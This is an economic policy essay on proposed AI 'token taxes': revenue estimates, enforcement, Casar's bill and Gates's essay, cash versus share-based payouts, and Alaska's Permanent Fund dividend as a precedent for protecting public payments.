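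Iselin and Nunn agree with ITIF that revenue would rise. In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), they project that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, to federal revenue by 2030. But the gain would be about twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income. Iselin told Axios that without big changes to how capital income is taxed, the government "will be leaving a lot of revenue on the table" (*Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026).

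The research organization RAND is more pessimistic in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*. It expects large-scale replacement of workers to hurt the budget as a recession would, even if those workers eventually find jobs with similar pay, because households that lose their wages spend less. Higher corporate tax receipts wouldn't make up for the lost income tax. RAND argues that if monopolists own most AI systems, most of the replaced wages would become profit, and corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor.

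### Which owners profit

RAND's condition about monopolists raises the question of whether AI developers in particular are gaining income. The labor share can't show this, because capital can gain at labor's expense without AI developers gaining much.

The insurer in the example replaced $40 of a clerk's time on each claim with an AI system costing $10. The table adds invented costs for the AI developer, and then a price war that cuts the developer's charge to $3 per claim.

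| Where the clerk's $40 goes | AI costs $10 per claim | AI costs $3 per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer or its customers | $30 | $37 |
| Owners of chips, data centers, power and land | $6 | $3 |
| AI developer's staff and research | $3 | $3 |
| AI developer's profit | $1 | −$3 |

The clerk loses $40 at either price. The developer's shareholders get $1 of that at the higher price and lose $3 at the lower one. If the developer can't raise its price again, it may go out of business, and the clerk's job would still be gone.

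Profit tends to go to whoever owns what is in short supply, which for now is computing power. Jensen expected a "massive supply/demand imbalance" in it to last well into 2027 and beyond, which lets owners of chips and data centers charge high prices. Company accounts from late 2025 showed this pattern. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, made a net profit of $31.9 billion on sales of $57 billion in the three months to October. In the three months to September, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion. Microsoft owned between a quarter and a third of OpenAI, so OpenAI's total loss was probably around $10 billion.

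An AI developer could have become profitable since then if its sales grew faster than its computing costs. The chipmakers' margins will also attract competitors. If chips become plentiful, land with a power grid connection may become the scarce resource, and its owners could charge more while everyone else in the supply chain competes.

Over longer periods, most of the benefit of new technology has gone to the people who use it. William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that competition passed most of the rest to customers as lower prices. If AI follows this pattern, cheap models will lower the price of insurance, software and legal advice, and the companies that built them will earn modest profits. That would be good for most people, but lower prices would do less for a clerk who has lost their job to AI.

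AI developers could still be an exception. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can afford to try, and a developer with the best model can earn money from customers who won't accept the second best. Investors who valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March were betting on something like this. The bet is reasonable, but the public would also be making it by owning shares in AI companies.

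### AI shares as insurance against lost wages

In the earlier insurance example, AI shares paid $1,000 a year if AI changed little and $9,000 if it replaced much human work, each equally likely. But the $9,000 may be an average of two outcomes. Suppose that in half the cases where AI replaces much human work, a few developers keep the gains and the shares pay $17,000. In the other half, AI becomes cheap and the shares pay only $1,000. All three forms of help below are worth $5,000 a year on average.

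| Worker's yearly income | AI changes little | AI replaces work, developers keep the gains | AI replaces work, AI is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages alone | $60,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| With a fixed cash payment | $65,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| With AI shares | $61,000 | $62,000 | $46,000 |
| With a broad share index | $63,000 | $52,000 | $52,000 |

AI shares protect the worker well against powerful AI companies but hardly protect against cheap AI, where even the fixed payment is better. A broad index, which includes the businesses that use cheap AI, raises the worst outcome from $46,000 to $52,000, and the worst outcome should matter most to someone buying insurance.

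On January 27, 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it had trained cheaply, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of the company's value. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 1.5%. For that day, investors were pricing in a world where AI is plentiful and its suppliers are ordinary businesses, and most of the losses fell on those suppliers. Investors soon regained their confidence in Nvidia.

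A broad index also avoids deciding which companies count as AI companies, which Dynan and colleagues call a "daunting challenge". In one version of individual accounts they describe, each young adult would get shares in a fund that tracks nearly the whole American stock market. Such a fund leaves out unlisted companies, foreign companies and landowners. According to an estimate they quote, private firms now hold 19% of corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. The fund is also less varied than "broad" suggests, since seven technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500's value by late 2025.

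Neither kind of share is likely to pay out when workers need the money. Jensen observes that companies have often waited for a downturn before using new technology to replace workers, so layoffs caused by AI may also come when share prices are low.

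## What the token tax could raise, and what it would buy as cash or as shares

If a token tax raised $600 billion a year, the government could send every American about $1,750 a year in cash. If it instead bought shares that paid out 4% of their value a year, the first year's purchase would bring each person about $70 a year. Equal purchases would have to continue for about 19 years before the shares paid as much as the cash. The tax can raise that much only if Americans spend far more on AI than they do now.

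### How the government would collect it

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes how a token tax would be collected. AI companies would pay a percentage of what they bill for tokens. The company that owns the computers, such as Amazon or Microsoft, would keep its own count of the tokens and report the tax due. Cloud companies like these already record how much computing power each customer uses and whether it goes to training or running models.

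The second count is a check on cheating. Outsiders can't count the hidden reasoning that many models write before they answer. Software can also divide the same sentence into tokens in several valid ways, and an AI company could secretly answer with a cheaper model than the one it reports. If the cloud company's count doesn't settle the matter, Irwin and colleagues would tax the AI company on the average use of that kind of model, much as Norway taxes oil companies on an official "norm price". As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model. They concede that nobody has solved the technical problems of the first two methods, so for now auditors would need access to the companies' most valuable secrets.

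A percentage tax would avoid much of the metering of AI use that critics quoted by HedgeCo.Net doubt is practical. Auditors could check what customers paid against invoices and bank records, as they do for sales taxes. Counting tokens matters mainly when AI has no separate price, such as an assistant included in a $30 office software subscription or a free chatbot supported by advertising. The cloud company's count also gives little protection against Google, which runs its own models in its own data centers and would be checking itself.

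A fixed charge per token would be harder to get right. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, token prices fell roughly 200-fold a year for two years running. A charge of $1 per million tokens is 20% of a $5 price but 200% of a 50-cent price. Irwin and colleagues argue that tokens are a steadier tax base than computing power, because a developer that halves the computing needed for a task would still sell the same number of tokens. That is true of a fixed charge, but revenue from the percentage tax they propose would fall if competition led developers to pass the saving on to customers.

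Businesses could avoid the tax by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own chips instead of buying tokens. For example, a bank might pay $1 million a year for an AI service and be able to run a comparable open model for $1.2 million. A 35% tax raises the price of the service to $1.35 million, so the bank switches and saves $150,000. The government collects nothing, and the same work now takes $200,000 more in chips, power and staff. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware, but both are still research projects.

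Foreign competition is a smaller problem if the tax is based on the customer's location. Critics quoted in The AI Daily Brief warn that a tax on American AI companies would drive customers to foreign ones. Under the Oxford researchers' plan, a French company would owe US tax on its sales in Ohio, and OpenAI would owe none on its sales in France. European countries already collect value-added tax from foreign sellers of digital services this way. It would be harder to tax an American insurer that bought its AI through an office in Dublin.

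Electricity is much easier to meter. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on the power that larger data centers use, which would raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Raising $600 billion from the same electricity would require a rate of about $3.41 per kilowatt-hour, many times the price of the power.

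### Casar's bill and Gates's essay

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a token tax in the House in August 2026. The bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), went to the committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means. Companies would pay either 2% of the market value of the tokens their models process or 3% of their AI revenue, including some dealings with related companies, whichever was higher. These rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or lower and would rise with unemployment above that level, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. The bill's measure of unemployment includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs for them.

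Rep. Greg Casar said he chose two calculations for the tax so that companies could not lower it by redefining a token, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from his office, the company using an open-weight model would pay the tax, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. That condition would be hard to enforce. For example, a bank that installs a model and then doesn't replace two retiring bookkeepers could say it installed the model to provide faster service.

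The money would pay for jobs in areas such as child care, housing and infrastructure. Employers that received grants would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health insurance and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Casar calls a small universal basic income "dystopic", arguing that Americans want to work. If taxed sales reached $1.7 trillion, a 3% rate would raise about $51 billion, enough for roughly 640,000 jobs at $80,000 each. Those jobs would employ about a fifth of the 3 million people who would be out of work because of AI in Dynan and colleagues' job-churn scenario, though the higher rates would raise more by then.

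Unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, so the tax could go up even when AI didn't cause the layoffs. Casar would accept some slowing of AI. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, a May article, he called slower adoption by big companies "a feature as much as a bug", since delaying layoffs gives workers time to adapt. He also pointed out that an AI tax would raise money even if employers fired people before AI companies made a profit.

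Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder, called for taxes on both tokens and robots in an essay later in August. "The tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines," he wrote (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He told Axios that he had in mind a bigger change to the tax system than any in his lifetime (*Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*, 2026). Fortune reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with both taxes but was "perfectly fine" with proposals to tax the very rich more.

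Other supporters favor much lower rates than Bridgewater's 35%. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggests 10%, to roughly match employers' payroll taxes. He would put the money in a protected fund for displaced workers and decide later how to spend it. This avoids choosing between cash and shares before anyone knows how much damage AI will do, but a large unspent fund would tempt later Congresses to use the money for other things.

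### Do payroll taxes favor machines?

A 2020 paper by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo supports Gates's argument. They estimated that the United States taxed labor at an effective rate of about 25%, and equipment and software at about 5%. This gap gave companies a reason to automate jobs even when people could do them just as cheaply before tax. They calculated that the best combination of lower taxes on labor and higher taxes on capital would raise employment by about 4%.

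Erik Brynjolfsson, director of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, also sees an imbalance, because companies that replace workers with machines pay less tax in total. But he told The Wall Street Journal that correcting that imbalance could work better than a new tax on computing, according to PYMNTS. The most direct correction would be to cut payroll taxes. If a token tax did raise $600 billion a year, it could pay for cutting them by about a third.

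Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejects the comparison of tax rates in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*. Gates complains that companies can usually deduct the cost of a robot at once, but they can do the same with wages. A company that spends $100,000 on either reduces its corporate tax by $21,000. Michel thinks the 5% estimate is so low largely because Acemoglu and his co-authors misjudged the effect of these early deductions, which postpone tax rather than cancel it. He says total taxes on labor and capital are roughly similar, with a top federal rate of about 40% for both, counting the taxes on both corporate profits and dividends.

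That leaves the employer's payroll tax, which Michel says workers really pay through lower wages. If an insurer is willing to spend $53,825 on a clerk, it offers a salary of $50,000 and sends the other $3,825 to the government. If Congress abolished the tax, insurers competing for clerks would push the salary up to $53,825. The clerk would cost the same as before, so the insurer would have just as much reason to buy an AI system.

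This works as long as people accept the lower pay. A translator who would do a job for $100 after tax, and loses a quarter of her fee to income and payroll taxes, has to charge $133. If an AI system costs $120, the client will choose it, even though she would have done the job for $100 without the taxes. Taxes on work favor machines in cases like this, and also when a minimum wage stops pay from falling. But many workers can't turn down a job over a somewhat lower wage, so the bias is probably much smaller than you'd expect from the tax rates.

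The gap is also too small to justify Bridgewater's 35% rate. Weinberg's comparison supports a rate of 10%, and even the gap that Acemoglu and his co-authors found is only 20 percentage points. A 35% tax needs another purpose, such as raising money for shares or slowing automation.

### When taxing AI makes sense

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood would tax AI mainly when people consume it. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), they distinguish AI services sold to final customers from AI that businesses use as capital in production. A tax on a household's AI tutor works like a sales tax, but a tax on an insurer's AI system raises insurance costs for businesses such as bakeries and trucking companies, which in turn raises costs for their customers.

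The extra cost can also build up from one company to the next. A software firm buys $100 of tokens and pays $35 in tax, then sells an AI service to a hospital for $200. If the hospital owes 35% on the $200, it is partly paying tax on the software firm's tax. A hospital that built the service itself would pay the tax only once, so large organizations would have an advantage over small ones that rely on suppliers. Michel makes the same criticism of taxes on chips and data centers.

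Irwin and colleagues agree with Korinek and Lockwood, and would exempt AI that businesses sell to other businesses. However, they also want the tax to remove the incentive to replace workers, which the exemption would leave in place. The AI system that replaced the insurer's clerk could go untaxed, because it is a business purchase and the insurer's customers buy insurance rather than tokens.

Bridgewater can't exempt businesses from the token tax if it wants to end AI's tax advantage over human workers. A tax on households alone also couldn't raise $600 billion a year, because each of the roughly 130 million US households would have to spend around $13,000 a year on AI. A tax that pays for large share purchases therefore has to fall mostly on business use, which Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning counts against.

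They see a stronger case for new taxes if labor's share of income falls a long way. The United States gets over three-quarters of its tax revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, according to Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*. In the model that Irwin and colleagues take from Korinek and Lockwood, the most that taxes on labor can raise, as a share of GDP, is

labor share ÷ (1 + ε × labor share),

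where ε measures how much taxable pay shrinks when tax rates rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP with a labor share of 60%, and 33% with a labor share of 40%. American governments at all levels collect only about a quarter of GDP from all taxes combined. Even a very large shift toward capital would therefore leave room to tax labor, though people with falling wages might not stand for it. In the more distant future, when AI systems might accumulate resources for their own use, Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments may want to tax those resources directly.

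A tax also can't both slow AI sharply and raise a lot of money from it, as Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center. If businesses respond to the tax by using much less AI, there is less to tax. Casar's aims of saving jobs and paying for new ones therefore compete, although a bill that saved jobs would have less need to pay for new ones.

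With a 35% tax, a company that has $135 to spend on AI would buy $100 of tokens and pay $35 to the government, so the tax would take 26% of the original spending. If every customer kept its total spending fixed in this way, $1.7 trillion of untaxed spending would yield about $444 billion instead of $600 billion. If customers cut their use by half, it would yield $300 billion.

Gordon and Patel would rather raise taxes on capital income, such as corporate profits and capital gains. These taxes would reach landlords, chipmakers and insurers as well as AI developers, which matters if most of the gains go to companies that use AI. They would also apply to profits that have nothing to do with AI.

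### Is $600 billion plausible?

If Bridgewater's $600 billion estimate, reported by Hedgeweek, is for 2030 alone, customers would have to spend about $1.7 trillion on taxed AI that year. If it is the total for 2027 through 2030, the tax would raise an average of $150 billion a year from about $430 billion of annual spending.

| | $600 billion in one year | $600 billion over four years |
|---|---|---|
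| Average revenue per year | $600 billion | $150 billion |
| Taxed spending needed per year | $1.7 trillion | $430 billion |
| Cash per person per year | $1,750 | $440 |
| Yearly income per person from one year's share purchases, at a 4% payout rate | $70 | $17 |

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualized sales were a little over $20 billion and Anthropic's were about $9 billion. Even if their combined sales had since grown tenfold, they would be less than a fifth of the $1.7 trillion that the one-year reading requires American customers to spend, and some of those sales are outside the United States. OpenAI told investors in early 2026 that it expected more than $280 billion of worldwide revenue in 2030, which is about a sixth of $1.7 trillion. A 35% tax on all of that revenue would raise about $98 billion.

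A broader forecast supports the same conclusion. The consulting firm Bain estimated in September 2025 that AI companies would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing power customers would want, and that they would fall $800 billion short, which implies worldwide sales of about $1.2 trillion. Forecasts of AI revenue have quickly become outdated, usually because they were too low, but the four-year total is much easier to believe. Revenue that doubled every year from $40 billion in 2027 to $320 billion in 2030 would reach it.

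Michel uses an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending in a single year to measure spending on AI's capital inputs, such as chips and data centers. Thirty-five percent of that would be $490 billion, but a token tax wouldn't apply when companies bought those inputs. It would apply later, and only if customers paid for the tokens the inputs produced.

The Treasury would also gain less than the tax collected. A new business tax leaves companies with less to pay out as profits and wages, so Congress's estimators usually assume that each dollar it raises reduces other tax revenue by 20 to 25 cents. A $600 billion token tax would improve the budget by $450 billion to $480 billion. If the government gave away the full $600 billion, as cash or as shares, it would have to borrow the other $120 billion to $150 billion or find it elsewhere.

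### $1,750 now or $70 a year

The one-year figure is still useful for comparing cash with shares because it gives the largest sums Bridgewater's estimate allows. Divided among 343 million people, $600 billion is $1,750 each, or $7,000 a year in cash for a family of four. If the family got $7,000 of shares instead, with a payout rate of 4%, it would receive $280 in the first year.

The next year's purchase adds another $280, and the shares already bought may have risen in value. The table assumes that the government spends the same inflation-adjusted amount every year and that nobody sells.

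| Income per person in the year | Cash | Shares, no growth | Shares, 3% growth after payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $1,750 | $70 | $70 |
| Year 5 | $1,750 | $350 | $370 |
| Year 10 | $1,750 | $700 | $800 |
| Year 19 | $1,750 | $1,330 | $1,760 |
| Year 25 | $1,750 | $1,750 | $2,550 |
| Year 30 | $1,750 | $2,100 | $3,330 |

With 3% growth, the yearly income after *n* purchases is $70 × (1.03ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.03. It reaches $1,750 when 1.03ⁿ = 1.75, after about 19 years. The wait depends only on the payout rate and growth, not on the size of the tax, because a smaller tax reduces the cash and the shares in the same proportion.

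Because the shares pay less in the early years, their total payments take even longer to overtake the cash. By the nineteenth year, a person on the cash plan has received about $33,000 and a shareholder about $16,000. The shareholder's total doesn't become larger until the thirty-fifth year. Someone who is 55 when the plan starts would probably be better off with cash, unless they mean to leave the shares to their children.

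By the nineteenth year, though, the shareholder owns about $44,000 of stock. If Congress then abolished the tax, the cash payments would stop, but the $1,760 a year from the shares would continue. A person who put every cash payment into the same shares would also end up with $44,000, so the gap in wealth comes from saving, which the share plan makes compulsory. Compulsory saving may be the plan's greatest benefit for people who wouldn't or couldn't save otherwise, but it is a disadvantage for someone behind on the rent.

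The table's assumptions favor shares. A 4% payout and 3% growth add up to a 7% annual return after inflation, about the long-run average for American stocks, but large technology companies pay out much less than 4%. If the shares had the same total return but paid out 1%, each person's first-year income would be $17.50. The shares would grow by 6% a year instead of 3%, and each person's annual income would reach $1,750 after about 33 years.

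The public would also need a very large stake in the AI companies. Paying out $600 billion a year at a 4% payout rate would require $15 trillion of shares. By Senator Sanders' figures, the companies are worth about $14 trillion together. If they grew by 3% a year, they would be worth nearly $25 trillion after 19 years, and $15 trillion of shares would be about 60% of them. Bridgewater's gradual purchases would therefore give the public a larger stake than Sanders wants to take at once, unless the companies grew much faster or the government also bought shares in other businesses.

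### If share prices fall by half

A crash would delay the crossover, but the length of the delay depends on what happens to profits. The figures below keep the 4% starting payout and 3% growth and assume that prices never make up the loss.

| | Income per person before the fall | Income just after | Income reaches $1,750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fall | n/a | n/a | after about 19 years |
| Prices and payouts halve after year 10 | $800 | $400 | after about 24 years |
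| Prices and payouts halve after year 19 | $1,760 | $880 | after about 27 years |
| Prices halve after year 10, payouts hold steady | $800 | $800 | after about 15 years |

The last row shows why a fall in share prices can help people who are still buying, though not anyone who has to sell that year. If a company's share price halves and its dividend stays the same, each dollar invested buys twice the income. This would happen if investors had overvalued AI companies and then corrected their mistake.

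If the companies' profits fell by half, their sales would probably fall too, and so would revenue from the token tax. Cash payments would then shrink in the same year as the dividends, unless Congress found the money elsewhere.

### What a basic income would cost

A UBI of $1,000 a month for about 270 million adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year. That is more than two-thirds of the roughly $4.7 trillion in federal revenue that ITIF used as its starting point. A token tax that raised $600 billion a year would pay each adult about $185 a month. To cover the whole cost at a 35% rate, taxed AI spending would have to reach about $9.3 trillion a year, equal to 28% of today's GDP.

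Shares couldn't pay for it either. At a 4% payout rate, the public would need to own $81 trillion in shares, while the Federal Reserve's figures imply that all American households together own about $65 trillion.

The $3.2 trillion exaggerates the burden on taxpayers, because many people would pay for their own checks. A well-paid couple who received $24,000 and paid $24,000 more in tax would be no better or worse off. Karl Widerquist calculated in 2017 that a UBI of $12,000 per adult and $6,000 per child would cost $3.4 trillion before subtracting what people pay toward their own checks, and $539 billion after. A token tax at the top of Bridgewater's range could cover most or all of that net cost.

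Widerquist's lower figure, the net cost, depends on a 50% tax on people's other income until they have paid back their UBI. Net cost better measures how much money moves from some households to others, but the tax would discourage work more than the payments in the OpenResearch trial did.

### Taxing a company while buying its shares

Bridgewater's tax would lower AI companies' profits by whatever amount they couldn't pass on to customers. An AI company with $100 billion of sales and $20 billion of profit would owe $35 billion. If it raised prices enough to recover 90% of that without losing customers, it would still lose $3.5 billion of profit, or 17.5%. If investors valued it at the same multiple of profit, its shares would also fall by 17.5%.

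That makes the shares cheaper for the public to buy, at the expense of whoever owned them when the tax was announced. But as citizens own more of the company, they pay more of the tax themselves. If they owned 20% of this company, the tax would take $700 million a year from their share of the profits to buy them more shares.

It is unclear who would bear the rest. Irwin and colleagues warn that businesses may pass the cost on to consumers, as they do with tariffs, and want economists to simulate the effects before governments set a rate. A household that uses little AI directly could still pay through higher prices for insurance and software. If the tax added $600 billion to prices, it would cost the average person $1,750 a year. Equal cash payments would leave people who spend less than average better off and heavy spenders worse off. With shares, almost everyone would be worse off at first,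 because they would pay higher prices now and wait years for dividends.

The purchases would push share prices up. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in 2021 that each extra dollar investors put into the stock market raises its total value by about $5, because many large funds have to hold a fixed proportion of stocks and can't sell when prices rise. Many economists think this estimate is too high. Studies of single companies more often find an effect of about $1, since investors can sell one company's shares and buy similar ones. Some purchases have even less effect. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found that joining the S&P 500, which obliges index funds to buy a company's stock, raised the stock's price by an average of 7.4% in the 1990s but by less than 1% in the decade before their study.

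AI companies are too large a part of the market for investors to replace them easily, so each dollar spent on their shares would probably raise their total value by $1 to $5. Spending $600 billion on companies worth $14 trillion would then raise their value by between $600 billion and $3 trillion, or 4% to 21%. At the upper end, the government would pay about 10% more on average than if prices had not risen, and each person's first-year income would fall from $70 to about $64. The tax would leave taxpayers with less to invest, which would offset some of the rise.

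### Would the plan subsidize AI companies?

Buying an asset at a fair price is not a subsidy. If the government pays $50 billion for shares worth $50 billion, citizens own something of equal value. The charge that the plan is public support for the industry holds only if the government pays too much or provides money that companies could not have raised from anyone else.

When the government buys existing shares, their current owners gain from higher prices. Whether they gain overall depends on who bears the tax. If companies bore a quarter of a $600 billion tax, their profits after corporate tax would fall by almost $120 billion a year. If the companies were valued at twenty times profit, that would reduce their value by about $2.4 trillion. The first year's purchases would add between $600 billion and $3 trillion, so the result for shareholders could range from a loss of $1.8 trillion to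 a gain of $600 billion. If customers bore the whole tax and kept buying as much AI, shareholders would gain across that whole range of price effects, as the critics say.

When the government buys new shares, only part of the cash is a subsidy. If government demand raises a company's share price by 5% and the company sells $50 billion of new stock, it receives about $2.4 billion more than it would have for the same shares without that demand. The benefit would be much larger if the capital shortage that Jensen predicted in Bridgewater's July call left an AI lab with no willing private investors. With hundreds of billions of dollars to spend every year, the government could keep weak companies going, and citizens would own shares in any that still failed.

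Japan's central bank bought stock funds from 2010 until 2024 and came to own about 7% of the market, though it was not trying to help any particular industry. Ben Charoenwong, Randall Morck and Yupana Wiwattanakantang found that the purchases raised share prices and led the affected companies to issue more stock. The companies mostly kept the money as cash and short-term investments instead of spending it on equipment or research. AI labs short of computing power would be more likely to spend it, which would make buying their shares a more effective subsidy than Japan's purchases were.

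The government could avoid most of this by buying existing shares in a broad index. The $600 billion would be less than 1% of the value of the shares American households own. Even if Gabaix and Koijen are right, prices would rise by less than 5%, and most of that gain would go to the owners of companies outside the AI industry.

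## Whether ownership keeps benefits out of politicians' hands

Jensen's claim that shares leave politicians less control over benefits is true of each year's payment, because company directors would decide the dividends on shares held in a citizen's own name. It is only partly true otherwise, because Congress could still stop buying shares for people and could tax or restrict the shares they already had.

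| | Who can stop future benefits | Who can take back or restrict what people already have | Who sets the yearly payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI that Congress funds each year | Congress | Nobody, in practice, since people have the cash | Congress |
| Public wealth fund | Congress, by ending new contributions | Congress, by spending the fund or changing its purpose | Congress, within any limit it sets for itself |
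| Direct ownership | Congress, by ending the purchases | Congress, through taxes, limits on sale and the rules for other benefits | Company directors |

Congress could write a UBI into permanent law, as it did with Social Security, so that payments wouldn't depend on a yearly vote. Social Security checks have also risen automatically with prices since 1975. But retirees don't own their future benefits. The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that Congress can change them, and in 1983 Congress raised the retirement age and began to tax some of the payments.

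Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank UBI, public funds and individual shareholdings by how much control over capital they give people. UBI ranks lowest because its recipients can influence companies only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them. Trammell and Ho describe a common worry that, because welfare states grew up when elites needed skilled and cooperative workers, elites might stop paying for them once machines do the work. They add that this may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labor has little market value. Social Security is good evidence for their doubt, though retired people also vote in large numbers.

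### Alaska protects the fund but not the dividend

Alaska offers the longest test of whether a public fund can protect a yearly payment. Since 1976 the state's constitution has required it to put at least 25% of its oil and other mineral royalties into the Permanent Fund. The state can't spend the principal without amending the constitution. But the investment income goes into a separate earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority vote, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*.

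A state law sets the formula for the dividend. The fund's managers add up its net income for the last five years and take 21% of the total, which is slightly more than one average year's income. Half of that goes to eligible residents in equal checks. The legislature followed this formula for more than thirty years.

In 2016 the legislature approved about $1.362 billion for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it. Overriding the veto required the votes of three-quarters of the legislators. The legislature met in July but didn't vote on an override. Each resident got $1,022, about half of what the formula would have paid.

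State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature promise the fund's income to residents in advance, so that the money would be transferred automatically and no governor could veto it. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted each legislature and governor to stay in control of spending. The court held that the 1976 amendment makes an exception only for money going into the fund, not for money coming out. The dividend therefore needs a new appropriation every year, and the governor can veto it like any other. The Alaska Department of Law pointed out that, under the ruling, the legislature's own cut in 2017 was also constitutional.

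The formula is still law, but by 2025 the state had not used it for a decade (Stone, 2025, *2025 PFD applications are open now through March 31*). The table combines the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, which runs to 2024, with later announcements.

| Year | Dividend | How the state arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $2,069 | Formula |
| 2012 | $878 | Formula, after the financial crisis |
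| 2015 | $2,072 | Formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor's veto |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Budget negotiations, with high oil prices |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Budget negotiations |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Budget negotiations, including $200 of energy relief |

The formula kept politicians from setting the dividend, but it didn't make the dividend steady. The dividend fell by 58% in the four years after 2008 without anyone voting to cut it. People who own shares directly would face the same kind of drop.

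Unlike the earlier cuts, the later ones came while the fund was doing well. Since 2018 the state has taken up to 5% of the fund's average value each year to pay for both dividends and public services. This draw grew from $2.7 billion in the first year to $3.8 billion in the year that paid for the 2025 dividend. Meanwhile, each resident's dividend fell from $1,600 to $1,000, and dividends' total share of the draw fell from 38% to about 16%. After inflation, the 2025 dividend was the smallest in the state's history (Stone, 2025, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*). Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed about $3,900, but an Alaskan governor can only cut a budget line, not raise it (Alaska Public Media, 2025, *Alaska Legislature finalizes $1,000 PFD, vote expected as soon as Tuesday*).

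The proposals in 2026 covered a similar range. A House committee wanted to pay a dividend of about $3,800 by spending nearly half of the state's rainy-day fund, or $1,500 as a fallback, while Senate leaders held out for $1,000. "We have schools that are falling apart," said Senator Bert Stedman, quoted in KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). The final dividend was $1,200, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Brad Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, calculates that the formula would have paid about $3,900 and that the state kept about $1.8 billion by paying less (Keithley (2026), in *PFD cuts leave money on the table*).

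Residents did benefit from that money. The fund provides about two-thirds of the state's general revenue, and Alaska has no income tax or statewide sales tax. But a $2,700 cut hurts poor households most because it takes the same amount from a cannery worker as from a surgeon, while an income tax that raised as much would take more from the surgeon.

Politicians who set a payment can raise it before elections, and the conservative site Must Read Alaska's *Politicized?* claims that they do. The record since 2017 gives this only weak support. Dividends averaged about $1,760 in the five election years and $1,230 in the other five. Most of the gap comes from 2022, when oil prices rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine. Without that year, the election-year average is about $1,370. The dividend in 2020, also an election year, was lower than those in 2019 and 2021.

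The dividend's future also depends on elections. Stone (2026) reports in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program* that Walker, running for governor again in 2026, proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000. At an interest rate of 4%, $1,000 a year forever is worth $25,000, so residents would have received 40% of that. The winner, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, wants to amend the constitutional clause on the fund. Keithley (2026) warns in *The fiscal amendment* that merging the fund's two accounts would protect the government's revenue but not the dividend, unless the amendment guarantees the dividend too.

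A federal fund would start with less protection than Alaska's. Congress would create it by ordinary law and could pass another law to spend it, including the principal. The 5% limit on payouts in the Sanders bill, for example, would last only until a later Congress changed it.

Norway has kept to a spending limit with weaker legal protection than Alaska's formula. Its parliament agreed in 2001 that the government should spend, over time, only the expected real return on the national oil fund. The guideline set this at 4% of the fund's value a year, and since 2017 it has been 3%. The government may spend more in a recession, as it did during the pandemic in 2020. The money goes into the national budget, not to households directly. With the fund at roughly 20 trillion kroner in late 2025, 3% is about 107,000 kroner (around $10,000) per resident in services and lower taxes. Norwegian parties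 have mostly respected the limit because they agree on it, and there is no household payment for them to cut when money is short. Norway is therefore good evidence that politicians can preserve a public fund, but not that they would preserve a dividend.

### Could Congress take the shares back?

The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. Shares in citizens' own names would therefore be much safer from outright seizure than shares in a government fund.

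Democracies have taken over individual accounts before. In 2008 Argentina moved the private pension savings of more than nine million people into the state system. Two years later Hungary did much the same by telling savers that they would lose future state pension rights if they kept their private accounts, and about 97% gave up the accounts. Savers in both countries got promises of state pensions in return, so they exchanged property for a benefit that later governments could change. Politicians could present the money as public because the contributions had been compulsory, and they could say the same about shares bought with a token tax.

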